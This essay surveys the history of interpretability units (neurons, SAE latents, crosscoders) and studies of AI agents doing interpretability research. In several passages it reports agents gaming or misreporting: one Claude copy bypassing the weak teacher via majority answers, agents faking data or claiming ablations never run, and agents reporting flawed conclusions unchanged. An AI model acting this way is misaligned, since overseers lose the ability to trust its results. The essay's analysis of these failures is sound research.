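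Shai also pointed out that researchers use "feature" loosely, sometimes for any representation and sometimes for an SAE latent. This affects the dates in the table, because under Olah and colleagues' 2020 definition of a feature, researchers in 2023 changed their method of finding the unit more than the unit itself.

### How far did data take researchers?

Researchers found most of the anomalies by looking at real networks, but they could rarely tell from these observations what unit to use instead. The neuron that responded to turtles and divers fitted three explanations, and feature splitting was consistent with both finer features and combinations of features. Szegedy and colleagues came closest to finding a new unit in data alone when they concluded in 2013 that meaning lies in the whole activation space, but they had no way to choose among its directions.

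Data became more useful once SAEs gave researchers latents to test as a candidate unit. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers that differed only in their random seeds and looked for each latent's closest match in the other model. The median correlation was 0.72 for latents and 0.46 for neurons, which is good evidence that latents are the more reproducible unit. The SAE data also corrected the theory. The toy model had led Bricken and colleagues to expect roughly evenly spaced features, but they found clusters of related ones, which they mainly attributed to features having similar effects on the output.

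Researchers expected cross-layer superposition before they had clear evidence of it, which makes it the strongest evidence that data did not raise all the problems. The closest thing to an observation of it is in informal notes that Anthropic published in January 2024. In a one-layer model trained to keep few neurons active, one neuron responded to three unrelated patterns, including "it's" and "many of". No other neuron distinguished these patterns, but the model distinguished them by combining that neuron with the residual stream.

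Anthropic described this as a possible case of cross-layer superposition and asked outside researchers to build a toy model of it. But the example was one neuron in an unusual model, and it did not involve two layers sharing a computation.

### What were toy models good for?

In the most important cases, researchers used toy models to choose between explanations of something they had already seen. The toy model of superposition showed that a shortage of dimensions could produce neurons that respond to several features. Chanin and colleagues' four-feature model showed that absorption can occur without a small dictionary or overlapping features. Both models let researchers change one suspected cause while holding the others fixed.

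The best counterexample is Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data, in which SAEs explained most of the variance without finding the true directions. Only a toy dataset could have shown this anomaly so directly, because nobody knows the true directions in a language model.

Anthropic found another anomaly in a language model that had an unusual design but was not a toy. The researchers allowed very few neurons to fire and removed the path that normally carries information around them. One neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns, after which the model predicted words such as "was", and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy", after which it predicted "acy".

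To show how this could work, they gave a small example in which a neuron's activity x is 1, 2 or 3 for three different features. Suppose the output layer gives three possible next words these scores:

x, 3x − 3, 5x − 8

The scores are (1, 0, −3) when x is 1, (2, 3, 2) when x is 2, and (3, 6, 7) when x is 3, so a different word scores highest each time. All three features lie along the same direction and differ only in strength. This counts against treating directions as the unit, as does Black and colleagues' finding that scaling up the activations for a cougar changed the model's prediction to a cheetah. The three-word example is weaker evidence about ordinary models, which are under no pressure to use a single neuron at a time.

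### Where did the replacements come from?

Sparse coding fits the claim that researchers took the new unit from theory in another field. The theory led them to look for a sparse, overcomplete set of directions, but they chose the method for finding it based on experiments and engineering constraints. Bricken and colleagues found serious overfitting when they tried standard dictionary-learning methods, and they settled on the sparse autoencoder (SAE) partly because they could train it on billions of activations.

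Crosscoders fit the claim less well, because the main argument for them came from the transformer's architecture. Parameter decomposition is the strongest counterexample. Sharkey notes that neuroscientists mostly study neural activity and have not converged on anything similar, perhaps because synapse strength is much harder to measure. The method borrows a general principle, minimum description length, which favours the shortest complete description of the data. But interpretability researchers themselves proposed weight components as the unit, in response to problems with their own dictionaries.

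### What published papers leave out

All these judgements depend on the order in which things happened, and papers often present a tidier order. Arora and colleagues present their theory before their tests, but data had already shaped the theory before it was published. The original version implied that a word's vector should roughly match the average of the vectors of the words around it, but the actual similarity was only about 0.58. They revised the model to allow a linear transformation between the two, which raised the similarity to about 0.95.

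Bricken and colleagues' paper moves from the toy model to a language model with little discussion of the failures in between. The January 2024 notes describe one. The team had first tried dictionary learning on small networks that classify handwritten digits, expecting an easier problem. Many of the latents looked interpretable, and most seemed to be templates for different ways of drawing a digit.

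The researchers hoped that the error would stop falling sharply once the dictionary had enough latents, which would have suggested a true number of features. They found no such point. A low error required either about as many latents as images or many active latents per image. They switched to language models without solving the problem. The paper does not report this sign of trouble with latents, which they met before publishing their main success.

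Some observations are published late or never. Sharkey mentioned that researchers had noticed shrinkage in private correspondence, so it is unclear when it was first observed. People can also confuse the order of published work. A reviewer mistook Conjecture's report for a reproduction of Anthropic's results, which came out ten months later, and corrected the review after Sharkey pointed this out. Sharkey guessed that the report had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. Anthropic was already exploring SAEs as one of several options, so the method would probably have been developed soon anyway.

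## What have AI agents done when they met signals like these?

An AI agent's log can record every experiment and result, including the many steps that published papers leave out. Researchers have recently begun to study logs from agents doing interpretability research. These agents have searched dictionaries for latents, explained latents and circuits, and tried to build better SAEs. In nearly all of this work, people chose the unit of analysis beforehand, so the logs show how agents handle an odd result about one latent or component, but give much less evidence about whether an agent would question the unit.

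### Finding the latent for a concept

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents the same 20 tasks. In each task, the agent had to find the single latent that best represents a given concept, such as cats, Portuguese or clinical symptoms. The dictionaries came from two layers of Gemma 2 9B and had 131,072 latents each. An agent could write its own texts and see which latents fired on them and how strongly.

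Tan and colleagues then scored the chosen latent on texts that the agent had never seen. They averaged three scores:

- **Rank** compares how prominent the latent is with how prominent an expert's choice is. If r and r_exp are their average positions when all latents are sorted by strength, the score is 100 × 2r_exp / (r + r_exp).
- **Activation** measures how well the latent separates texts with the concept from other texts, some of them deliberately confusing.
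- **Steering** measures how much more of the concept appears in the model's output when researchers add the latent's direction to its activations.

| Score | Expert's latents | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Activation | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |
| Overall | 85.6 | 65.8 (Kimi K3) |

Part of the gap comes from the study's design. The expert's latents score 100 on rank by definition, and Tan and colleagues had checked most of them against the evaluation texts before fixing them as the reference. The reference wasn't always the best choice. For property listings, two latents that agents preferred scored 90.0 and 94.4 on steering, against 39.4 for the expert's, although the agents' latents also made much of the output incoherent.

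The individual cases show more than the averages do about how agents notice these signals. In the cat task, Claude Opus 5 found a latent that fired at 32.9 on a sentence about a cat asleep on a windowsill. It then tested "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", and the latent fired at 44.0 and 24.5. A rival latent responded to the sleeping cat almost as strongly, but fired at only 1.3 on "copycat killer" and not at all on "catalytic converter". Opus 5 concluded that the first latent detected the letters "cat" and submitted the rival, which was also the expert's choice. Testing the unrelated phrases was good practice, because a researcher who read only texts about cats would have accepted either latent.

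The explanation may still be wrong. While looking for Portuguese, Kimi K3 found a latent with the same number in the same layer's dictionary. That latent fired at 35.3 on an English text about shopping at a market and at 39.8 on the Spanish translation, and neither text contains the letters "cat". It may respond to many kinds of text, as dense latents do. The published readings from the cat task can't rule this out, because all the readings for this latent come from texts that contain "cat". Opus 5 was right to reject the latent in either case.

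The same model did much worse on Portuguese. In one run, Opus 5 wrote a passage about a bakery trip in Portuguese, Spanish and English, which was the comparison it needed. The latent it submitted fired at 3.8 on the Portuguese, 1.2 on the Spanish and 4.5 on the English. Adding that latent's direction never made the model write Portuguese, and the overall score was 13.9.

Two other agents seem to have noticed a flaw in the reference itself. GPT-5.6 Sol found that the expert's Portuguese latent fired at 33.7 on an English description of the language and at 21.0 on a passage in Portuguese. Claude Opus 4.8 found that it fired at 45.6 on a French text about Brazil and at 10.0 on a Portuguese text. Both submitted latents that did not fire on these misleading texts. Sol's latent separated the evaluation texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the expert's did. But its average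 position was 643, against 13 for the expert's, so its rank score was about 4 and its overall score was 64.2. The expert's latent, which Kimi K3 submitted, scored 95.0 despite the anomaly.

GLM-5.2 dismissed a warning in the symptom task. It had rejected three latents for good reasons. One fired on all kinds of medical text, one missed a sore throat, and one fired more strongly on a customer's complaint about a damaged product than on symptoms. The latent it chose fired at 70.3 on an accountant's history that covered his family, job and allergies but no symptoms. GLM-5.2 called this response negligible in its report. Tan and colleagues concluded that the latent responds to the format of clinical notes. When they added its direction while the model was introducing itself, the model produced a patient's medical history.

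In the Portuguese and symptom cases, the agent designed the right experiment but misread the result. More testing also made little difference to the scores of two similar models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had 60 runs each. Opus 5 submitted the expert's latent in 25 runs and Sonnet 5 in 24. Opus 5 tested that latent and then chose another in 27 runs. Sonnet 5 did so in only nine, and more often passed over the latent without testing it. Opus 5 scored 65.4 overall and Sonnet 5 scored 65.0.

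Every task required exactly one latent. An agent could have noticed feature splitting or absorption but could not have submitted it as an answer.

### Explaining latents and circuits

An agent that explains a latent in words has more room to report something odd. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools to explain latents in Gemma 2 2B. The agent could write texts meant to disprove its own hypothesis, sample weak activations as well as strong ones, and steer Gemma. The researchers scored each explanation mainly by how well a language model could use it to predict where the latent fires.

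On one latent, the agent hypothesized that the latent was polysemantic and tested four theories in five rounds. It then stopped investigating and reworded its explanation 45 times for a 2% gain in score. In other runs, it reached a correct explanation partway through, then refined it into a worse one.

The scoring encouraged this. Across 27 latents, the agent's explanations averaged 81.6%, those from a standard method that writes one explanation from examples averaged 83.8%, and those from human experts averaged 67.6%. The experts tried to cover exceptions and weak activations, which made their explanations harder for the scoring model to apply. For one latent, "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on one of the tests, while a human explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. The agent also seldom used the steering tool because steering results didn't raise the score,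 although the tool could have identified latents better described by their effect on the output. A short script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one scored higher than both the agent and the standard method.

A designer can instead tell the agent what to look for. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe an agent that keeps several hypotheses about a latent. It tests each on 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 that should not, then ranks the hypotheses on seven measures. If hypotheses with different meanings do about equally well, the agent flags the latent as polysemantic. It flagged one latent whose leading explanations were that it responds to computer code with equations and that it responds to terms from medical research.

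Here people had already specified both the anomaly and the response. The rule is also crude, because two equally wrong explanations would trigger it too. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined hypothesis outranked the original for 64% to 83% of latents, depending on the model. But four rounds of refinement produce four refined hypotheses alongside the original, so picking one of the five at random would select a refined one 80% of the time.

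Explaining a circuit requires causal claims. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers trained to run known programs, such as counting or sorting. Their agent received the circuits' 163 parts and had to work out what each one did. It observed a part's activity, proposed a role, and tested the proposal by changing the activations. If the test refuted the proposal, the agent tried another, up to a total of three per part.

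The best model picked the right role from five categories for 79% of the parts, and another described the overall task correctly for 83% of the circuits. In a hand-checked sample, the three stronger models almost always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but they were less good at testing those hypotheses. In one example, an agent hypothesized that a part detected spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to test whether the part mattered for spam, but not whether it used earlier words. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error.

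Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, without the fixed procedure. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases, relied on observation in 12, and guessed the task from examples in the other four without loading the model. It still identified the tasks as accurately as the structured agent, at 77%, so a score based on final answers would not have shown the difference in method. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a worse version of the problem, in which agents claim to have run ablation studies that the code doesn't support.

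A final test used a circuit that adds three numbers in the language model Llama 3 8B. Some of its ten parts looked important in the activations but had little effect when researchers changed them, so an agent had to notice that the two kinds of evidence conflicted. Human judges rated eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct and none wrong. They rated seven of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong, and Khan and colleagues found that Gemini often treated signals correlated with the answer as causes.

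### Improving the SAE itself

In 2026, David Chanin, the first author of the absorption study, asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the benchmark of synthetic activations. The benchmark has about 16,000 known features, some correlated or arranged in hierarchies, and the SAEs have only 4,096 latents. The best existing design, a Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries, had an F1 of 0.88, which measures how well its latents fired when the right features were present. A probe trained on labelled data reached 0.97.

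Chanin ran Claude in a loop. In each round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes, and wrote a report. By morning the F1 score was 0.95, and within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, it was 0.97. The average similarity between the latents' directions and the true ones rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

The idea that most impressed Chanin came from a 2010 method called LISTA, which he had not heard of. Claude's version corrects the SAE encoder's first guess using the error that guess leaves, with the correction scaled by 0.3. Claude found the method online, adapted it to SAEs and combined it with nested dictionaries without prompting. SAE researchers had paid little attention to this part of the sparse coding literature. An agent that can search many fields quickly may help researchers find such methods sooner.

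Some of the gains came from options already in Chanin's code or from his suggestions, rather than from Claude's own ideas. In one round, a bug meant that the experiment tested nothing, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. It found the mistake only after Chanin asked it to check whether the code was running. Claude also tended to build on the first ideas that worked, and Chanin had to push it towards different ones. He suspected that reading its own earlier reports made it stick to the same approach.

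In follow-up work, further correction steps made the SAEs explain more of the variance but match the true features less well. On a language model, researchers would have seen only the better reconstruction. A reader of Chanin's account found it odd that latents could fire at almost the right times while their directions were noticeably wrong. Chanin checked this by training a decoder with perfect activities and the same number of latents. Its similarity to the true directions reached only about 0.87, so the small dictionary explained most of the mismatch.

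It is unclear whether the improvements carry over to language models. The correction seemed to break language-model SAEs at a weight of 0.3, and at smaller weights Chanin could not separate its effect from noise. Testing one change properly can cost over $1,000. He also suspected that Claude had tuned its methods too closely to one synthetic dataset, since Claude was improving the same score he used to judge it. Another researcher's agents instead removed latents that contributed too little to the reconstruction, and reached an F1 of 0.989 on the task.

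This is difficult partly because researchers don't know how far to trust the scores used on language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a way to check such scores using 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, deliberately damaged versions, and a perfect SAE built from the true features. A useful score should at least rank these correctly.

The task also left less room to question the unit than any of the other tasks did. SynthSAEBench builds its activations from directions, so Claude could find a better way to recover latents, but no experiment on the benchmark could show that directions are the wrong unit.

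### Agents with a looser brief

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (October 2025) describes trials in which the company gave its agent, Scribe, more freedom. In one, researchers gave Scribe the DNA model Evo 2, an SAE and the genome of a bacterium, and asked it to find interesting latents related to known biology. The latents it picked out included one for ribosomal RNA that the Evo 2 paper had already described.

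Broad knowledge can help an agent notice that a pattern is interesting. Goodfire gives the example of a DNA model that behaves differently at the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. An agent would recognise these as the codes that mark where a protein ends, while a machine learning specialist might see them as arbitrary triplets.

But Goodfire also found its agents biased towards optimism. They treated flawed results, such as 100% accuracy caused by a bug, as breakthroughs. They described an F1 of 0.5 as a meaningful signal, or emphasised the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. When a bug blocked an experiment, an agent might generate artificial data instead. Like Chanin's agent, which mistook a bug for a failed idea, Goodfire's agents accepted the output without asking whether the experiment had worked.

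Goodfire's researchers responded by adding a second agent to criticise the first, sometimes while the experiment was still running. The second agent can catch errors in code or reasoning. The researchers also report that agents leave many promising side questions unexplored because they lack the guidance or intuition to consider them, and it is less clear that a critic would help with that. Goodfire has since begun selling a research agent called Silico for $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

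### When evidence doesn't change the conclusion

These lapses don't seem to be specific to interpretability. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains, including chemical analysis and circuit inference. Agents gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68% of the logs, and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. Some tasks had a set procedure, so an agent may have had no belief to revise. But in tasks that required testing hypotheses, agents still ignored evidence in 60% of the logs. The three models were older ones, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a language model labelled the logs.

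Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) included newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They gave each agent a description of the state of a scientific field and an unresolved tension from a published paper, so people had already found the anomaly. In 82.5% of 800 runs, the agent wrote down a critical flaw in its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. For example, an agent forecasting energy use recognised that its baseline was broken but did not make the one-line fix, and it opened its abstract with the faulty comparison. In 60.8% of runs, agents left contradictory evidence unaddressed.

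An automated judge assigned these labels. It agreed fairly well with human experts overall, but Fei and colleagues are less confident in the labels for the group of failures that includes the 82.5% figure. They also point out that when an agent has written that its result is unreliable, software can refuse the report until the agent deals with the problem. The software has nothing to check in the log, though, if the agent never considered a second hypothesis. GLM-5.2's symptom latent is a failure that such a check could address, because the contrary number was in the agent's records. An agent that assumes latents are the right unit and never thinks of another would be much harder to catch.

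*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, November 2026) came closest to locating where the reasoning fails. Seven models experimented on simulated networks of 20 genes with invented names. Each network had one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The models could raise, lower or block genes and observe three traits, and they had to name the fault before trying to restore the traits to normal. On one set of 20 networks, Claude Opus 4.6 restored the traits in every network but identified the fault in only 55%.

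Missing evidence didn't explain most of the errors. In 43 of 60 networks, the initial symptoms fitted both the real fault and another one, but at least one available experiment could distinguish the two. Agents ran such an experiment in 91% of sessions on these networks, yet named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. Their choice of experiments was only slightly better than random, as 24.1% of their experiments could distinguish the faults, compared with 19.2% of random choices.

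Gogleva and colleagues then gave all seven models the same records of past experiments, with different amounts of help:

| Help given with the record | Accuracy across models |
|---|---|
| Two possible causes and the results each predicts | 0.88–1.00 |
| Two possible causes | 0.51–0.74 |
| Neither | 0.37–0.77 |

When given the predictions, the models could find the decisive result in a long record and use it, but every model did worse when it had to derive the predictions itself. Recognising an anomaly in interpretability also requires deriving predictions. Someone has to work out that a latent for words starting with S should fire on "short" before they can recognise its failure to fire as an anomaly. In their worst cases, GLM-5.2 and Opus 5 failed at an easier stage, where the task description already implied what a good latent should do.

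The comparison is limited because the models had to answer within about 1,000 tokens, which leaves little room to work out how a network of 20 genes would behave, and because Opus 4.6 is older than the strongest models in SAEScientist-Bench. Agents' accuracy was 71% when they had pushed the faulty gene or signal both up and down, but 4% when they had pushed it only one way. Testing in both directions may have helped, or agents may have tested more thoroughly once they already suspected the right cause.

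The models were also poor at recognising inconclusive results. When two causes predicted almost the same outcome, the models correctly said the evidence was inconclusive in only 30% to 53% of cases. Otherwise, they usually picked the cause whose prediction was numerically closer. Researchers studying feature splitting also had inconclusive evidence until they used a different kind of test.

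## Would an agent have noticed the signals that people noticed?

Nobody has tested whether an agent given the image classifiers of 2016 or the dictionaries of 2023 would notice what people noticed. We can only infer an answer from what it took to see each signal and from what agents have done in comparable situations. Noticing an oddity, judging that it counts against the current unit, and proposing a new unit are separate steps. Researchers often took them years apart, and an agent could be good at one and bad at the others.

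### How visible was each signal?

Some signals appeared in a number researchers already tracked. Researchers found others only by reading examples or comparing latents with a known right answer, and in one case the usual score hid the problem. For SAEs, the usual score was the reconstruction error for a given number of active latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues note in *SAEBench* that most earlier work judged progress by proxy measures of unclear practical relevance. An agent told to improve such a score would therefore have been doing much the same job as many researchers.

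The last two columns of this table are inferences, since no one has run these tests:

| Signal | What it took to see it | Agent told to improve the usual score | Agent told to explain the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | A count that researchers already kept | Would very likely notice and revive them | Would notice, but might skip them |
| Error that larger dictionaries hardly reduce | Results from many dictionary sizes | Would see slower gains and keep tuning | Might ask what the error contains |
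| Mixed neurons | Reading examples, including weak ones | Would probably miss them | Would very likely notice them |
| Absorption | A full list of right answers | Would probably make it worse | Would notice only if it tested where a latent should fire |
| Massive activations | Splitting the score into parts | Would probably take the score as success | Might notice if it trained a second SAE |

Dead latents are the easiest case for an agent. Reviving them improves reconstruction, so an agent scored on reconstruction would have had a reason to try remedies until one worked. It might never have asked why the latents died, since the remedies work even if the cause is unknown.

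The floor under the reconstruction error is harder to see because no single training run shows it, and Gao and colleagues had to fit a formula to many runs to find it. An agent might fit the same formula to plan its next run. But if its task was to improve the score, it would probably treat the floor as a limit on the score and not ask what the floor implied about the network.

In 2017, a natural score for neurons was Bau and colleagues' count of the concepts that a layer detected. A neuron that responded to both cats and cars could count as a good cat detector, so an agent trying to raise this score would have had no reason to look further. An agent told to explain the neuron would have looked at examples that activated it and very likely seen both cats and cars. For some neurons, such as the one that responded to "prime factors" and "International Coven", the agent would also have needed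 examples that activated the neuron less strongly.

Absorption is worse for an agent that follows the score, because absorption improves the score. An agent that pushed for sparser dictionaries would have increased absorption and recorded an improvement. An agent told to explain latent 6510 would have read its top examples, written "words that start with S" and been right about almost all of them. To find the S words that don't activate the latent, it would have had to list other S words and check each one. That test is easy to run, but the agent has to think of it, and the agents in the gene-network study did much worse when they had to work out an explanation's predictions themselves.

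When a model has massive activations, even a sensible extra check can miss the problem. Delisle and Tan found that, across all latents, the more important ones were slightly more likely to recur in another training run, with a rank correlation between 0.11 and 0.19 in every model. In the five worst-affected models, more important latents were less likely to recur, but only within about the top 150. An agent that calculated one correlation for the whole dictionary would have found nothing wrong. An agent told to explain the network would probably have started with the most important latents, most of which would not have recurred in a second SAE. One clue was visible in a single run, where removing one latent from an SAE on GPT-2 could raise perplexity by 17%.

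Cross-layer superposition doesn't fit in the table because the idea came from theory. An agent that only looked for anomalies in its results would have had nothing to notice.

### Noticing and judging

People often noticed signals early but interpreted them late or wrongly. Nguyen and colleagues left the turtle-and-diver neuron unexplained, and Gao and colleagues mistook the opposite pairs of dense latents for a training failure. An agent that dismissed dense latents would have made the same mistake as experienced researchers.

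Agents sometimes report oddities that nobody asked about. *Infinity Machine* (2026), an account of a self-improving research agent, describes several cases, including one agent that noticed two benchmark files were identical byte for byte. Two others reported that the program supplied for checking their work crashed because it still contained unfilled placeholders. Unlike a crashing program, though, a latent that doesn't fire on "short" doesn't get in the way of the task.

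An agent may also use an oddity to raise its score without asking what it means. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. One copy noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. The researchers disqualified the result. *Infinity Machine* reports four cases of agents gaming a score. In two of them, the agents had described the trick in their reports before the operator found it, so reading those reports would catch some cases.

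### What agents would have had in their favour

An agent can examine far more of a network than a person can. Elhage and colleagues judged 600 neurons by hand, while the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents. The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 latents automatically would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the same rate, describing 34 million would cost about $29,000. Automatic descriptions would have helped most with signals that appear in examples, and much less with absorption, because a description based on the texts where a latent fires doesn't cover the texts where it should fire but doesn't.

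Agents can also repeat experiments cheaply, and people found several anomalies only by repeating experiments. Nanda's replication showed that the ultra-rare latents shared a direction, and comparing SAEs from different runs revealed the problem with massive activations. Anthropic's nine agents did 800 hours of work in five days, for about $22 an hour. They closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak teacher and the best the strong model could do, whereas two researchers had closed 23% in seven days. Anthropic suggests that running many experiments might make up for a lack of research taste.

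That seems plausible when there is a score for picking out the good ideas. The agents' best method also worked on maths and, less well, on coding, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Researchers have no score for whether they are using the right unit, so it is less clear that more experiments alone would have led an agent to a new unit.

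Knowledge of other fields might have helped an agent most with proposing a unit. In 2017, when *Feature Visualization* raised the problem of choosing better directions, Arora and colleagues had already used sparse coding to separate mixed word senses. An agent that had read both papers might have connected them years before people did. This is speculative, but Claude did something similar when it found a 2010 sparse coding method for Chanin.

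### What would have held them back

Agents that can find a fact when asked often don't look for it unprompted. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) asked eight models with web search whether particular public figures were still alive. They also asked for recommendations for which someone who had recently died would once have been an obvious choice, such as who could write a new foreword. At high reasoning effort, the models answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions correctly in nearly all set-ups. With the models' own search tools, accuracy was a median of 27.5 points lower on the recommendations than on the direct questions. They also followed the searches in 15 set-ups with a shared search tool, and in 13 of these, over 75% of the failures occurred because the agent never checked whether the person was still alive.

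This is only an analogy, but it fits absorption well. An agent could easily check whether latent 6510 fires on "short", but the difficult part is thinking to check.

Agents may be worse at noticing anomalies during long investigations. In *InquiTree*, Cui (2026) planted false results in simulated investigations based on 30 neuroscience papers, with models such as GPT-5 and o3 as the researchers. When asked to judge the scientific validity of each false result on its own, many models did about as well as guessing. Within an investigation, the share of false results that led an agent to repeat the study immediately could be even lower. The two measures are not strictly comparable, since an agent may doubt a result without repeating the study. The models tested are also well behind current ones.

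In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 of model use, and had each paper's authors grade the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. Changing the unit of analysis requires almost the opposite, because someone has to decide that a problem is too serious for a caveat. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same faults.

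*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses in backtracking and self-checking. Nine agents wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, and none of the 135 submissions met all the conditions set by the scientists involved. Most failed a check for honest reporting, but GPT-6 Astra passed it on 11 of its 15 submissions. Agents may therefore become reliable at recording what they saw before they become good at interpreting it.

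*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to how developers train these systems. Published papers leave out most failed attempts, so a model learns little about when to abandon a hypothesis. Training on human preferences then pushes its answers towards the consensus. In the paper's experiment, 12 models from four providers proposed similar hypotheses. Anthropic's agents also settled on similar ideas at first, but giving each agent a different starting point, even a vague one, helped a lot.

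Bisht and colleagues limit their argument to the natural sciences, where checking an idea can take months. Much work in interpretability is faster to check, because a researcher can change an activation and see the effect almost at once. Their main historical example also applies to people as much as to models. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a crystal pattern that accepted theory ruled out. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation, but other scientists were hostile to it for years.

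### Why a replay of the history would prove little

An agent given an old network might recall what people found instead of discovering it, because current models were probably trained on text about polysemantic neurons, superposition and absorption. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to account for such recall when testing agents this way.

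An agent running Claude Opus 4.1 received the components of six circuits that people had already analysed. For each component, it proposed hypotheses, chose experiments and revised its view, using about 14 tool calls. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. The agent came fairly close to the human results, but so did a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and answered once.

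One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without any experiments, it listed the attention heads and their jobs from memory. The memorisation was easy to overlook because Claude had not mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, and its answers contained mistakes. One sign of it was that an explanation from the simpler system used the original paper's term "name mover". For another circuit, Claude did not say that it knew the paper, but it could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

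Haklay and colleagues then mixed the experimental results with shuffled copies of the same results. If Claude were relying on memory alone, the mixing should have made little difference. Accuracy held up until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then fell substantially. Memory therefore can't fully explain the agent's success. At lower noise levels, Claude may have remembered the answer or recognised the pattern despite the noise, and the test can't distinguish the two.

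Scoring an agent by its agreement with published work can also penalise it for noticing evidence against that work. A published analysis had labelled one head in the language model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A score based on matching the published label would still count the agent's finding as an error.

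As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of two attention heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change is small, the heads probably do similar jobs. This scores an agent's grouping of the heads without relying on a human answer. On the circuit for names in GPT-2, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. On four of the five tasks tested, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more closely with the experts' groupings. But the method takes heads as given, so an agent would get no credit for discovering that a head is the wrong part to study.

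Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested rediscovery more broadly in *FIRE-Bench*. They gave agents the research questions behind 30 published studies of language models, but not the experimental designs or conclusions. They broke the agents' conclusions into separate claims and compared these with the published findings. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, had an average F1 of 46.7 out of 100. Most of the runs took place in August 2025, so the score is weak evidence about current models.

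The differences between tasks are more informative. One task was to find how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The best agent scored 91.7, but the task description already specified what to vary. Another study examined racial bias in medical predictions by removing every racial cue from the patients' notes and then adding back only a label. All the agents skipped the removal step, and two scored zero. Chanin and colleagues needed similar control when they made one feature depend on another without changing how often either occurred.

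All three agents tested averaged below 25 on ten further tasks, half of them about analysing neural networks. Some of these failures came from running out of time rather than poor reasoning.

Wang and colleagues found that models had no consistent advantage on papers published before their training data ended. On hard tasks, two models did better on later papers, although some groups contained only two papers. But Cui found that performance dropped on papers published after the cutoff. Neither result rules out the possibility that a model would rely on memory for a subject as widely discussed as superposition. FIRE-Bench also supplies the research question, so someone has already noticed what to investigate. For example, a task that asked whether neurons respond to unrelated things would give away the anomaly.

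### Three fairer tests

One way to test this is to use a model that has read nothing written after a certain date. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained only on text available by the end of that year. The 2015 model would predate the discovery of the neuron that responded to turtles and divers. But these models only fill in missing words, so they can't plan or run experiments.

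The models with early cutoffs that can write text are small, and most were trained only on much older text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several with cutoffs between 1875 and 1930, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained that model on text from before 1931 and describe it in *Introducing talkie* (2026). They hope to test whether such models can arrive at later discoveries. When they showed such models examples of Python code, the only correct programs the models wrote were single lines or small changes to the examples.

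Later knowledge can also leak into a model. Talkie had information about Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations, and Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to help turn it into a conversation partner. A model with a 2015 cutoff could learn from far more text and code, but turning it into an agent might require examples from newer models, which could also leak later knowledge. The training task matters too. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* was trained to explain why observations such as the photoelectric effect conflict with nineteenth-century physics, after someone else has pointed out the contradiction.

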